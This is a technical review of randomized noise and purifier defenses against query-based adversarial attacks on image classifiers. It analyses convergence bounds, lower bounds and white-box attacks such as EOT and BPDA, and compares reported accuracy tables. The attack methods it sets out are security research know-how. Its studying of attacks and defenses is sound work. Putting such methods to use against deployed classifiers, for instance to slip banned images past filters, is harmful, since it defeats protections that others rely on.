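For a linear loss, both limits are also too large by a factor of about √d, because a random move of length μ√d changes the loss by only about μ. The two overestimates cancel in the ratio of the bound with noise to the bound without it, which is why that ratio is so close to the linear result even though the bound itself is extremely large.

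In the CIFAR-10 example with ε = 0.1, the theorem sets μ to about 0.0018. At ν = 0.02, α is about 11 and the bound grows 278-fold, from 5.8 × 10¹⁵ steps to 1.6 × 10¹⁸. This is an upper bound on the steps needed, as Qin and colleagues say in the main paper. They call it a lower bound in the supplement, but the proof doesn't support that. The linear calculation is better evidence of a slowdown because it gives the actual accuracy of the estimate instead of a limit on it.

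The proof also overlooks a way in which noise helps the attacker. Adding μu and νv to an image has the same effect on average as adding one Gaussian with standard deviation √(μ² + ν²). The noisy attack therefore works on a smoother loss, whose gradient has a Lipschitz constant of at most √d L₀/√(μ² + ν²). Qin and colleagues use the larger value √d L₀/μ, as if the defender's noise did no smoothing. With the smaller constant, the bound rises by a factor of

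(1 + √2α)² / √(1 + α²).

For large α, this grows like 2α instead of 2α². At α = 20, the proved slowdown falls from 858-fold to 43-fold.

The table gives the factors for ν = 0.02. The columns for the linear model count directions, and the last two columns count steps in the bound.

| Probe size μ | Noise ratio α | Linear, one-sided | Linear, symmetric | Theorem 1 | Theorem 1 with the extra smoothing |
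|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 200 | 80,001 | 20,001 | 80,567 | 403 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 801 | 201 | 858 | 43 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 15 | 6.6 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

The linear columns don't shrink the same way because a linear loss has no kinks to smooth out. How much a real attack gains from the smoothing depends on how jagged the classifier's loss is at scale ν.

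The guarantee also requires much smaller steps. For a fixed target δ, the theorem's step size shrinks by the same factor as the number of steps grows, so that the noise averages out. An attacker who keeps the old step size will mostly move the image at random.

### A pool of purifiers

A random choice of purifier can replace the Gaussian noise. Guo and colleagues train purifiers on images from three white-box attacks, using two network designs, each in two sizes, for 12 combinations. They list six purifiers in the pool, one for each pairing of attack and design.

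PuriDefense encodes each patch of an image with a randomly chosen purifier, then reconstructs the image from the joined results. If the defender chose one of six purifiers for the whole image, two queries would use the same one a sixth of the time, and the difference between their scores would then contain no error from the choice. Choosing a purifier for each patch makes exact repeats very rare, because a 3 × 3 grid of patches has 6⁹ combinations, or about 10 million.

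The theory in the paper is simpler than the method. It assumes that each query goes to one purifier chosen for the whole image, so that the attacker's estimate is

ĝ = [f(m₁(x + μu)) − f(m₂(x))] / μ · u,

where m₁ and m₂ are independent random choices from the pool. The purifier diversity D is the largest distance between two purifiers' outputs for the same input. Theorem 1 of Guo and colleagues gives a bound of order

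L₀(f)⁵L₀(m)³Rd²γ / (εδ²), with γ = 4D²/μ² + 4(D/μ)L₀(m)√d + L₀(m)²d.

The expression for γ is a perfect square, (2D/μ + L₀(m)√d)². Relative to the bound for a single purifier, where D is 0, the pool contributes a factor of

(1 + 2D / (μL₀(m)√d))².

This has the same form as the factor for Gaussian noise. Two noisy copies of an image are typically ν√(2d) apart, and setting D to this distance and L₀(m) to 1 gives (1 + 2√2α)². The coefficient of α is twice that in Qin and colleagues' theorem because the proof compares both purifiers with a third one, which counts the distance twice. Comparing the two directly gives (1 + √2α)², as in the theorem.

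If the outputs of two purifiers differ by 0.01 in every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image, D is about 0.55. With μ = 0.001 and L₀(m) = 1, the factor in the theorem is 441, or 121 without the detour. The linear model gives about 101 if the outputs always differ by this much in a random direction, because the difference then changes the score by about 0.01.

Unlike Gaussian noise, the disagreement needn't be spread evenly over all directions. If it lined up with the gradient of a loss with slope 1, it would change the score by 0.55, and the linear factor would be about 300,000. A shift that large would also change the label of an image with a margin of 0.5. The defender faces the same trade-off as with noise, because a transformation that makes the scores hard to compare can also make them wrong.

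### Does a larger pool mean more diversity?

Guo and colleagues conclude that robustness grows with the number of purifiers, but this assumes that D, the maximum distance between any two purifiers, grows with the size of the pool. They say that they can't measure D directly and that they link it to pool size by intuition. Adding a purifier can't lower D, but it raises D only if the new purifier disagrees with an existing one by more than any pair already does.

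The maximum distance D is hard to measure because it covers every possible input. One unusual purifier can also make D large even if the defender rarely selects it. The average distance between outputs on a set of test images would be easy to measure and more useful, since the attacker's error depends on typical differences.

A simple model suggests that the benefit levels off quickly. Suppose the purifiers come from one training process, and that their scores for a given image are independent with variance s². If the defender has n purifiers and chooses one at random for each query, the difference between two scores has an average variance of

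2s²(n − 1)/n.

This is 0 for one purifier, s² for two and 1.67s² for six. An unlimited number would give 2s², which is 20% more than with six.

Training also tends to reduce diversity, because each purifier learns to recover the same clean image. Perfect purifiers would return identical outputs, and D would be zero. The outputs of good purifiers have to vary in ways that affect the attacker's small differences without affecting the label, and the theorem doesn't show how to build such a pool.

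### Shared noise and fresh noise

Optimisation theory makes the same distinction between noise that both queries share and fresh noise for each query. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) studies convex losses of the form F(x; X), where X is random and the goal is to minimise the average over X. RND fits this description, with X as the defender's noise and F(x; X) = f(x + νX).

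If the attacker can evaluate two images under the same X, order d/ε² steps are enough to get within ε of the minimum, with an extra logarithmic factor for losses with kinks. With only one evaluation for each X, some losses require at least order d²/ε² steps. The second result extends a technique from Shamir's *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2012). RND draws new noise for every query, so the attacker gets only one evaluation for each X.

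Shared noise can even speed the attack up. For losses with kinks, Duchi and colleagues recommend first moving the image by a random step and then measuring the slope from there:

ĝ = [f(x + νv + μu) − f(x + νv)] / μ · u.

This is the RND estimator with v₁ = v₂. The random step makes the probe unlikely to start at a kink, where one-sided differences perform worst. If ν is large enough compared with μ, the estimate's mean squared length falls from order d² to order d log d. A defender who reused the same noise for both queries would therefore give the attacker this improvement.

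The extra factor of d for fresh noise comes from a conflict over the probe size. A small probe magnifies the noise, and a large one measures the slope of an overly smoothed loss. To keep the smoothing error within ε, μ can be at most ε/(√d L₀). If each score has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the noise then adds σ²d²L₀²/(2ε²) to the mean squared length of a symmetric estimate. The standard argument for convex losses turns this into about

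T = σ²d²L₀²R² / (2ε⁴)

steps. In the CIFAR-10 example with σ = 0.02, that is about 19 million, compared with about 300,000 for exact scores.

The conflict does not arise with a linear loss, because a large probe measures its slope as accurately as a small one. Duchi and colleagues similarly report that the gap between single and paired evaluations generally disappears for linear losses. The factor of 1 + 2α² is therefore the effect of noise at a given probe size, and an attacker may be able to lower it by choosing a larger probe.

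More elaborate methods depend less steeply on ε but more steeply on dimension. Duchi and colleagues cite one whose error shrinks in proportion to d¹⁶/√T, a guarantee that is useless for an image with thousands of numbers.

### What no attacker can avoid

Lower bounds are more valuable to a defender than the theorems behind RND and PuriDefense, because they apply to every possible method. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, consider smooth losses that curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. If each score has an independent error of variance σ², then for any method there is a loss on which the average error after T queries is at least of order

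√(dσ²/T),

once T is large enough. Without noise, each halving of the remaining error on such a loss takes roughly the same number of queries. With noise, halving the target error eventually quadruples the total. Jamieson and colleagues stress that their results shouldn't be compared with those for shared noise, because the two settings are incompatible.

Their σ is constant, whereas RND's noise changes the score less where the loss is flatter. The noise still has some effect where the gradient is zero, because curvature also makes the score change when the input moves. For f(x) = ½‖x‖² with CIFAR-10-sized inputs and ν = 0.02, the standard deviation of the score is about 0.025 at a distance of 1 from the minimum and 0.016 at the minimum.

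For L₀ = R = 1, Duchi and colleagues' lower bound for single evaluations is the smaller of dσ/(4√T) and 1/4. With d = 3,072 and σ = 0.02, getting within 0.1 of the minimum therefore takes at least about 24,000 queries on the hardest loss in the class, which is more than the usual limit of 10,000.

But the lower bound of 24,000 queries is also less than the 300,000 steps in the earlier bound for exact scores, so it doesn't prove that noise of this size slows the best possible attack. The lower bound exceeds d/ε² only when σ is above 4/√d, or about 0.07. The theory leaves a wide gap between 24,000 queries and the 19 million steps of the simple method.

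The hard losses in that proof have the form c₁‖x − c₂X‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. They are randomly shifted, much like a loss under input noise. However, the problem is hard partly because of how the shifts are distributed, and RND always uses a centred Gaussian. The lower bounds are also about how close one gets to the minimum of a convex loss, whereas an attack on a neural network can stop as soon as the margin is negative.

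### When the attacker only compares scores

Random search never divides by μ, so noise can't inflate its estimates. It can still reverse the comparison between two images, making the attacker keep a harmful change or discard a useful one. Let h = f(x + μu) − f(x) be the true change in the loss. Qin and colleagues' Theorem 3 gives

P(wrong sign) ≤ 2L₀ν√d / |h|,

and Theorem 2 of Guo and colleagues gives

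P(wrong sign) ≤ 2L₀(f)D / |h|,

where h is now the change measured with one fixed purifier. Both papers treat these results as support for their defences, since the right-hand side rises with the noise or the diversity. But each is an upper limit on how often the defence misleads the attacker. A defence that never misled anyone would satisfy both inequalities, so they guarantee the defender nothing.

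The limits are also too loose to be informative. For CIFAR-10 with L₀ = 1 and ν = 0.02, the first limit is 2.2/|h|. If the service returns probabilities, the margin loss lies between −1 and 1, so |h| is at most 2 and the limit on the probability is always above 1. For a typical small change of |h| = 0.01, the limit is 222.

Qin and colleagues connect this theorem to the noise ratio by approximating |h| as L₀μ‖u‖, which makes the limit roughly 2α. That approximation holds only if u points along the gradient. A random Gaussian direction changes a linear loss by about μL₀, which is √d times smaller than their estimate.

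For a linear loss and a random Gaussian direction, we can calculate the probability exactly. The true change is μ times a standard Gaussian, and the noise adds an independent Gaussian that is √2α times as large on average. The two signs differ with probability

arctan(√2α) / π.

This is 4% at α = 0.1, 30% at α = 1 and 49% at α = 20, and at 50% the comparison would be no better than chance. So the linear model supports the papers' claim that more noise causes more mistakes, though their theorems don't prove it.

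Square Attack makes much larger changes than a typical gradient probe. Suppose it changes a 10 × 10 square of a CIFAR-10 image from one end of the ℓ∞ budget to the other, which moves 300 values by 0.1 each. If the slope has length 1 and is spread evenly with unrelated signs, the true change is typically about 0.031. With ν = 0.02, the difference in noise is about 0.028, and the comparison is wrong 23% of the time.

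For a 3 × 3 square, the true change is about 0.009 and the error rate is 40%, so noise causes more errors as the squares shrink. Real classifiers tend to have similar gradients at neighbouring pixels, so solid squares probably produce larger changes and fewer errors than these figures indicate.

The theorems also assume that the attacker measures the current image again for each comparison. Square Attack instead keeps the lowest loss it has measured, which noise tends to make too low. Out of 100 readings with the same true loss and a standard deviation of 0.02, the lowest is typically about 0.05 below the true loss. Once the attack stores that reading, it will reject most real improvements smaller than 0.05. This can stall the search even when most comparisons between fresh readings would be correct.

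Jamieson and colleagues show that, under Gaussian noise, a method that learns only which of two points has the lower loss can match the 1/√T rate of methods that use the scores. But its guarantee depends more heavily on the dimension d. It requires order d³σ²/ε² comparisons, while the lower bound for methods that see scores is of order dσ²/ε².

By contrast, Javeri and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability of a wrong sign under their defence. The bound is the angle between the true and reported gradients divided by π, minus a correction for curvature that grows with μd. On CIFAR-10 with μ = 0.001, the correction cancels the whole guarantee if both gradients have length 1 and Lipschitz constant 1.

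## Where does the attack end up when a transformation is in place?

A transformation can slow an attack without removing any adversarial examples, or remove some without slowing the search for the rest. The convergence bounds don't distinguish these cases, because they only guarantee that the attacker reaches a point where the loss is nearly flat.

With a fixed transformation m, the attack can succeed only if the defended loss F(x) = f(m(x)) is negative for some image within the perturbation budget, regardless of the number of queries.

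For example, suppose an image is a single number, the original is 0, and the attacker can change it by up to 1. Without a defence, the classifier is wrong for values between 0.3 and 0.4 and for values above 3, and right everywhere else.

| Transformation | Inputs within the budget that fool the classifier |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Round to the nearest whole number | None |
| Divide by 2 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
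| Multiply by 4 | 0.075 to 0.1, and 0.75 to 1 |

Rounding removes the adversarial region, because every permitted input becomes −1, 0 or 1. Dividing by 2 only moves the region, but would have put it out of reach if the budget were 0.5. Multiplying by 4, as an oversensitive purifier might, brings the old region closer and adds a second one.

The effect of a blur depends on which changes to the image cause the classifier to err. Suppose an image has two pixels, both at 0.50, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.05. The blur replaces each pixel with the average of the two. If the classifier errs when the pixels differ by more than 0.05, the blur removes the error by making them equal. If it errs when their average exceeds 0.53, the attacker can raise both pixels to 0.54, and the error remains because the blur leaves them unchanged.

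### Adversarial images that the transformation leaves alone

A fixed point is an image that a transformation leaves unchanged. Guo and colleagues use fixed points to argue that a single deterministic purifier m is unreliable. If x* fools the undefended classifier f and m(x*) = x*, then F(x*) = f(x*) < 0, so x* fools the defended classifier F too. They conclude that the purifier doesn't improve robustness at all in this case, and say that no existing work can rule the case out in theory.

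The argument omits the condition that x* must lie within the budget. If the original shows a cat, a clean photograph of a dog has a negative margin loss, and an ideal purifier would leave it unchanged, so it is a fixed point but not an adversarial example. Even with the condition added, "at all" is too strong, because the purifier may have removed adversarial examples closer to the original, which would help against an attacker with a smaller budget.

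The attacker doesn't need a fixed point either. Suppose 3-bit rounding is applied to a CIFAR-10 image whose values are spread evenly, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.05. The levels are 1/7 apart, so about 30% of the values are too far from any level to reach one. A fixed point requires all 3,072 values to be on a level, so there is almost never one within the budget. But the attacker can push about 70% of the values across a rounding threshold, which changes each rounded value by 1/7, nearly three times the budget.

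Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested the fixed-point idea on Defense-GAN, a purifier for handwritten digits. Its generator network turns a short code into an image of a digit, and Defense-GAN replaces each input with the closest image the generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched the codes for images that were close to the original but fooled the classifier. They found one every time, at about 1.46 times the average distance needed without the defence. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave these images unchanged.

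The real Defense-GAN finds the closest image by gradient descent, which is imprecise. An exact search would have left these images unchanged, but the errors in gradient descent moved them enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, designed for the imprecise search, succeeded 45% of the time, so the errors still gave some protection.

### The average loss under a random transformation

Against a random transformation, a gradient-estimating attack descends on the average loss. For Gaussian noise, this is the smoothed loss f_ν, apart from the small extra smoothing that the probe adds. By the bound used in the convergence proofs,

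|f_ν(x) − f(x)| ≤ νL₀√d.

For a CIFAR-10 image with ν = 0.02 and L₀ = 1, the bound is 1.1. A margin measured in probabilities is at most 1, so the bound never rules out that noise changes the sign of the loss. The actual gap depends on curvature. If the loss has curvature 1 in all 3,072 directions, noise raises it by ½ν²d, or about 0.61. If it has that curvature in only 50 directions, the rise is 0.01, and for a linear loss it is zero.

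Smoothing can remove a minimum. In one dimension, let the loss be −0.3 inside a dip of width 0.1 and 0.2 everywhere else, and let ν be 0.1. The average loss is lowest at the centre of the dip. There, the noisy image stays inside the dip 38% of the time, so the average loss is 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.38, or about 0.01. The average loss is therefore positive everywhere.

Averaging over the noise can also create a minimum. If two such dips have centres 0.2 apart, a noisy input from the midpoint lands in one of them 48% of the time, and the average loss there is about −0.04. Without noise, the loss at the midpoint is 0.2, so the classifier would be right.

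For a pool of n purifiers chosen at random, the averaged objective is

F̄(x) = [f(m₁(x)) + … + f(mₙ(x))] / n.

Guo and colleagues use a version of this average that smooths f after purification, but the attacker adds the probe before purification. The estimator therefore follows the average of the smoothed versions of f(mₖ(x)), which differs from theirs unless the purifiers pass Gaussian noise through unchanged.

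Guo and colleagues accept that a pool of purifiers still has adversarial points, but hope that these points differ between purifiers. An image that fools every purifier would defeat the pool. But a negative average loss doesn't guarantee that an image fools even half of them. If five purifiers each give a loss of 0.1 and a sixth gives −0.7, the average is about −0.03, although the classifier is right five times out of six.

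### One unlucky draw or failure on average

At the centre of the single dip, the average loss is positive, but the classifier gets 38% of queries wrong, so whether the attack succeeded depends on the definition of success.

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, argue that one misclassified run shouldn't count as a successful attack. Their purifier takes 1,500 small steps, each of which moves the image towards a more typical one and adds fresh random noise. They define the defended classifier by its average logits over all possible runs, so every image has one definite label. Their attack averages 15 runs at each step and rechecks any apparent success with 150. Some images changed label between batches of about 10 runs but were consistently classified correctly with about 150.

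The recheck matters because an attack makes many attempts and can stop at the first mistake. If the classifier gets a clean image wrong 1% of the time, an attacker who sends it 200 times has an 87% chance of seeing at least one error.

The table shows how often an image would count as adversarial under four definitions. The last row uses a majority vote as a simple stand-in for averaging logits.

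| Definition of success | Wrong on 10% of draws | Wrong on 60% of draws | Wrong on 95% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on one fresh draw | 10% | 60% | 95% |
| Wrong at least once in 10 draws | 65% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Wrong on all 10 draws | Under 1% | Under 1% | 60% |
| Wrong on most of 150 draws | Under 1% | 99% | Over 99% |

An attacker facing RND or PuriDefense gets one random draw per query, not Hill and colleagues' averaged classifier. A better measure for these defences is the share of fresh draws that the classifier gets wrong. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) measures this by creating each adversarial image once and testing it in 10 new runs. In one test, average accuracy was 85.5% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, but 77.3% when a single mistake at any time during the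 attack counted as a success.

The right definition depends on the application. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter needs the filter to make only one mistake, while a system that combines many video frames can tolerate a few mistakes.

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) compared a single run of a diffusion purifier with the average of 50 runs. Averaging raised accuracy on clean images from 85.7% to 92.9% but lowered it on attacked images from 40.2% to 35.3%. Averaging makes the defense return the most common answer more consistently, which helps the attacker once most runs give the wrong label.

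### What white-box attacks found

A successful white-box attack on the whole system, including the transformation, proves that an adversarial example exists within the attack's perturbation budget, and a black-box attacker could submit the same image. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that none exists, because a better attack might have succeeded.

Most of these tests use two techniques from Athalye and colleagues' paper. Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles random defences by averaging the gradient over several random draws. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) handles transformations that are hard to differentiate. It runs the real transformation but computes the gradient using a simpler function, often the identity, which treats the transformation's output as if it were the input.

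With these techniques, Athalye and colleagues broke cropping and rescaling, bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression and two methods that rebuild parts of the image. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0% even with the strongest of these defences. The root-mean-square change per colour value was 0.05, comparable to a full ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. On a 299×299 colour image, this is an ℓ2 distance of about 26, far above the budget of 5 in Qin and colleagues' experiments, so the result doesn't show whether adversarial examples exist within that smaller budget.

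They also attacked a defence that randomly resizes and pads the image. EOT reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though an image counted as adversarial only if the classifier got it wrong 10 times out of 10. The defence's designers had called an attack over many random choices computationally impossible.

More elaborate randomness made attacks harder to build. Sitawarin and colleagues drew on 33 kinds of transformation, applied several in random order and tuned their settings for robustness. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a standard EOT attack left 70.8% accuracy. Their own attack, which used a different loss, reweighted the gradients inside the network and combined several kinds of momentum, left 6.3%. On CIFAR-10, their attack left 29.9%, slightly less than the standard attack's 33.8%.

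For learned purifiers, the main obstacle was memory, because a diffusion purifier runs a network many times in sequence and ordinary gradient computation has to store every run. To use less memory, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed gradients through a version of the purifier with fewer denoising steps. Du and colleagues saved only the intermediate images and recomputed each step when needed, which gives exact gradients but takes about twice as long.

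The table compares robust accuracy under earlier or weaker attacks with robust accuracy under stronger ones. Unless stated otherwise, the tests used CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031.

| Defence | Earlier or weaker attack | Stronger attack | Source of stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend, which looks for the most probable nearby image | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
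| Tuned random transformations | 33.8% | 29.9% | Sitawarin and colleagues |
| The same on Imagenette, budget 16/255 | 70.8% | 6.3% | Sitawarin and colleagues |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0% | Lee and Kim |
| Score-based purifier with added noise | 66.9% | 33.5% | Lee and Kim |
| GDMP, a diffusion purifier | 75.6% | 24.1% | Lee and Kim |
| DiffPure, the diffusion purifier of Nie and colleagues | 70.6% | 42.8% | Du and colleagues |
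| Hill and colleagues' purifier | 54.9% | 6.1% | Du and colleagues |

The DISCO result matters most for the fixed-point argument because DISCO is the deterministic purifier that Guo and colleagues tested. Adversarial examples still existed with DISCO in place, but BPDA failed to find many of them. The last row is a similar case. Hill co-wrote both papers, and the later paper's version of the purifier, which has a smoother network, still scored 49.8% under BPDA.

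The remaining 42.8% for DiffPure is harder to interpret, because those images may have no adversarial example within the budget or the attack may have failed to find one. The result also depends on the budget. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Du and colleagues' attack left 77.7% accuracy.

Simple transformations did no better in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026), which used visible perturbations to attack images of web-shop pages shown to AI agents. On 60 pages, accuracy with JPEG compression fell from 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the defence to 8.3% when the attacker did. With Gaussian noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%.

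### A high score under a weak gradient

PurSAMERE, a deterministic purifier by Hoang and colleagues, appears to be an exception. It kept 69.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who knew its weights and its fixed random numbers. Hoang and colleagues quote results between 5% and 39% for diffusion purifiers whose random numbers the attacker knew.

But the white-box attack on PurSAMERE uses BPDA with the identity as its gradient approximation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that this approximation works fairly well for blurs and JPEG, which change images little, but poorly for diffusion purifiers, which change even clean images substantially. At the setting that scored 69.1%, PurSAMERE can move an image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 3, while an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.74, so the identity may approximate PurSAMERE's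 gradient poorly. DISCO and Hill and colleagues' purifier also looked fairly robust under BPDA, so the 69.1% is best treated as an upper limit until someone tests PurSAMERE with exact gradients.

### Does fixing the random numbers reveal the true robustness?

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, used the same random numbers when creating an attack and when testing it. This reduced a diffusion purifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.9% to 23.7%. With fresh random numbers, an EOT attack left accuracy at 59.3%. On ImageNet, fixing the random numbers reduced accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%.

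They regard the lower figures as the true robustness and attribute the rest to misleading gradients. They also criticise EOT because it optimises against the average of many draws, while the attack is then tested on a single draw.

This claim is too strong for a defence that draws new random numbers after it receives the image. The attacker has to choose one image before knowing the draw. An attacker who could choose the best image for each draw would do at least as well, so even perfect attacks could leave a gap between the two accuracies. In Yuezhang and Wei's tests, perturbations made for two different draws had an average correlation of 0.08. Most images had an adversarial example for a given draw, but the example usually changed from one draw to the next.

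Weak attacks probably explain some of the gap too. Du and colleagues used fresh random draws and still reduced the accuracy of two diffusion purifiers to about 42% and 35%. The fixed-draw figure applies if the defender reuses random numbers or the attacker can predict them.

With the random numbers fixed, Yuezhang and Wei also measured how much a purifier shrinks the region around an image. It reduced the typical length of perturbations from 1.00 to 0.24. Purifiers that shrank the region more tended to leave fewer adversarial examples. For one diffusion purifier, more purification reduced the output length from 55% to 20% of the input length, and accuracy under attack rose from 0.1% to 35.3%.

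However, purification didn't return the attacked images to the originals. It moved them from a distance of about 1.1 from the clean image to about 3.6. The purifier pulls nearby inputs together around a new point, so it protects the image if that point is far enough from images the classifier gets wrong. It mostly removes changes that make an image look unnatural and preserves those that lead to another natural-looking image, which are the kind the Defense-GAN attack used.

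### Does an endpoint matter if the attacker can't reach it?

A defender can argue that an adversarial example is harmless if finding it takes a million queries and the service blocks the attacker long before then.

Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on an attacker's computing power. They write that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. A query limit differs somewhat from a computing limit, because the service can charge for or refuse any query it receives but can't control what attackers compute on their own machines.

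The defender's argument therefore depends on whether the service can enforce the query limit. An attacker with many accounts may get more queries than the service intends, and one with a good copy of the system can search offline and send only the finished image. Extra queries help the attacker against PuriDefense. Its accuracy under Square Attack fell from 77.3% after 200 queries to 67.8% after 2,500, and may well fall further after 25,000.

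An attacker who can reuse an adversarial image can justify a longer search. An image that works once against a fixed transformation will work every time until the service changes the system. If the transformation is random, the image will keep fooling the system on the same share of draws.

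## Do measured attacks speed up and slow down as the theory says?

Random noise slows gradient-estimating attacks by about as much as the linear model predicts, as long as the noise is at most about twice the attacker's probe size. With more noise, the model predicts slowdowns too large for the published experiments to measure. Fixed transformations speed up some attacks and slow down others, which doesn't fit Guo and colleagues' claim that shrinking the image space always helps the attacker.

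Unless stated otherwise, the attackers in these tests take each score at face value and don't average repeated queries.

### A blur, a purifier and noise in the same test

Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. The table gives robust accuracy after 200 and 2,500 queries. The "surviving" columns give robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is roughly the share of correctly classified images on which the attack had not yet succeeded.

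| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | NES | Surviving | Square | Surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.8 | 83.4 / 11.9 | 88% / 13% | 26.6 / 0.9 | 28% / 1% |
| Spatial smoothing | 76.4 | 50.7 / 7.6 | 66% / 10% | 5.7 / 0.0 | 7% / 0% |
| DISCO, fixed | 86.3 | 83.0 / 34.7 | 96% / 40% | 21.0 / 2.1 | 24% / 2% |
| Noise, ν = 0.041 | 77.1 | 74.7 / 71.1 | 97% / 92% | 64.1 / 60.5 | 83% / 78% |
| PuriDefense | 84.1 | 84.2 / 81.8 | 100% / 97% | 77.3 / 67.8 | 92% / 81% |

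Both attacks succeed sooner with spatial smoothing, even after the correction for clean accuracy. The attacks may descend faster, or they may start from smaller margins. The blur lowers the classifier's clean accuracy by 18 points, so it probably also shrinks the margin on many images that the classifier still gets right, and a smaller margin takes fewer queries to remove. Separating the two effects would require comparing images that start with the same margin.

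DISCO, the fixed learned purifier, slows NES considerably. After 2,500 queries, 40% of the images survive, compared with 13% without a defence. This matters because the gradient theorem comes closer to describing NES than any other attack in these tests. Square does slightly better with DISCO than without a defence at 200 queries, but slightly worse by 2,500.

DISCO hinders NES but not Square, probably because NES probes are faint and unstructured, much like the noise a purifier learns to remove, whereas Square adds solid patches at the full perturbation budget. The images that survive are still not safe, since Lee and Kim's white-box attack left DISCO with 0% accuracy under the same budget.

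The ImageNet results use 2,000 images and half the budget, 4/255.

| ImageNet | Clean accuracy | NES | Surviving | Square | Surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.5 | 72.9 / 61.2 | 95% / 80% | 37.6 / 5.2 | 49% / 7% |
| Spatial smoothing | 68.2 | 71.5 / 59.4 | 105% / 87% | 28.8 / 2.3 | 42% / 3% |
| DISCO, fixed | 67.7 | 65.9 / 60.9 | 97% / 90% | 34.5 / 5.1 | 51% / 8% |
| Noise, ν = 0.041 | 64.7 | 64.0 / 63.0 | 99% / 97% | 62.3 / 60.1 | 96% / 93% |
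| PuriDefense | 66.7 | 65.5 / 62.9 | 98% / 94% | 65.0 / 59.1 | 97% / 89% |

A fixed defence can't classify more images correctly under attack than when there is no attack, so the 105% for smoothing suggests that the clean and attacked figures come from different sets of images. Differences of a few points therefore mean little.

The NES columns are also of little use for ImageNet, because the attack's steps were so few and so small that it failed on 80% of the images even without a defence. It used 100 points for each gradient estimate, so it could take at most 25 steps in 2,500 queries. If each step changed every colour value by the listed step size of 0.0005, the total change could be at most 0.0125, short of the permitted 0.0157. The 200-query results on CIFAR-10 have the same problem, because two steps of 0.01 can't reach the maximum change permitted there.

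On CIFAR-10, DISCO slowed SimBA, the random search that steps along one fixed direction at a time. The share of images that survived 2,500 queries rose from 3% to 18%. On ImageNet, DISCO lowered that share from 66% to 38%. The same purifier can therefore help or hinder the same attack, depending on the dataset, the classifier and the settings.

### How much does PuriDefense add to plain noise?

After 2,500 Square queries on CIFAR-10, PuriDefense has a robust accuracy of 67.8% and noise has 60.5%. Most of this gap comes from PuriDefense's higher clean accuracy. If noise had the same clean accuracy as PuriDefense and lost the same share of it to the attack as before, its robust accuracy would be 66.0%. On ImageNet, plain noise does slightly better than PuriDefense against Square.

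So random purification buys accuracy on ordinary images more than it buys extra slowdown.

Guo and colleagues also found that larger pools of purifiers resisted Square better. This is the direction their theory predicts, although pool size is only a stand-in for the diversity D in the theorem.

Adversarial training trains the classifier itself on attacked images. A classifier trained this way, which has no randomness, kept 67.3% accuracy after 2,500 Square queries, almost the same as PuriDefense. Putting PuriDefense in front of that classifier raised accuracy to 78.7%, so the benefits of the two methods at least partly add up.

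A purifier can also allow a defense to add more noise. Yoon and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 before purification, about six times the level that lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by 18 points without a purifier. They then average the class probabilities over several purification runs, which makes the prediction more reliable but also gives the attacker less noisy scores.

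### Checking the formula against query counts

The linear model's slowdown factors are 1 + 2α² for one-sided differences and 1 + α²/2 for symmetric ones, with α = ν/μ. These factors can be checked against data from Qin and colleagues, who ran several attacks with different values of ν and μ under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries.

The median query counts on CIFAR-10 are mostly multiples of 30 for NES and of 31 for ZO-signSGD. This suggests that each NES step used 15 pairs of opposite probes, and that each ZO-signSGD step used 30 one-sided probes plus one query of the current image. If so, each attack tests a different one of the two formulas.

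The published means leave out failed attacks, so the next table counts each failure as 10,000 queries, the fewest it could have needed. The probe size is always 0.01, so noise of 0.01 and 0.02 corresponds to α = 1 and α = 2. The last column is the slowdown the test would have recorded if every attack had failed.

| Attack and classifier | Predicted, α = 1 | Measured | Predicted, α = 2 | Measured | Ceiling |
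|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.7 | 37 |
| NES, WideResNet-16 (CIFAR-10) | 1.5 | 1.3 | 3 | 3.8 | 38 |
| ZO-signSGD, VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 3 | 2.3 | 9 | 5.1 | 29 |
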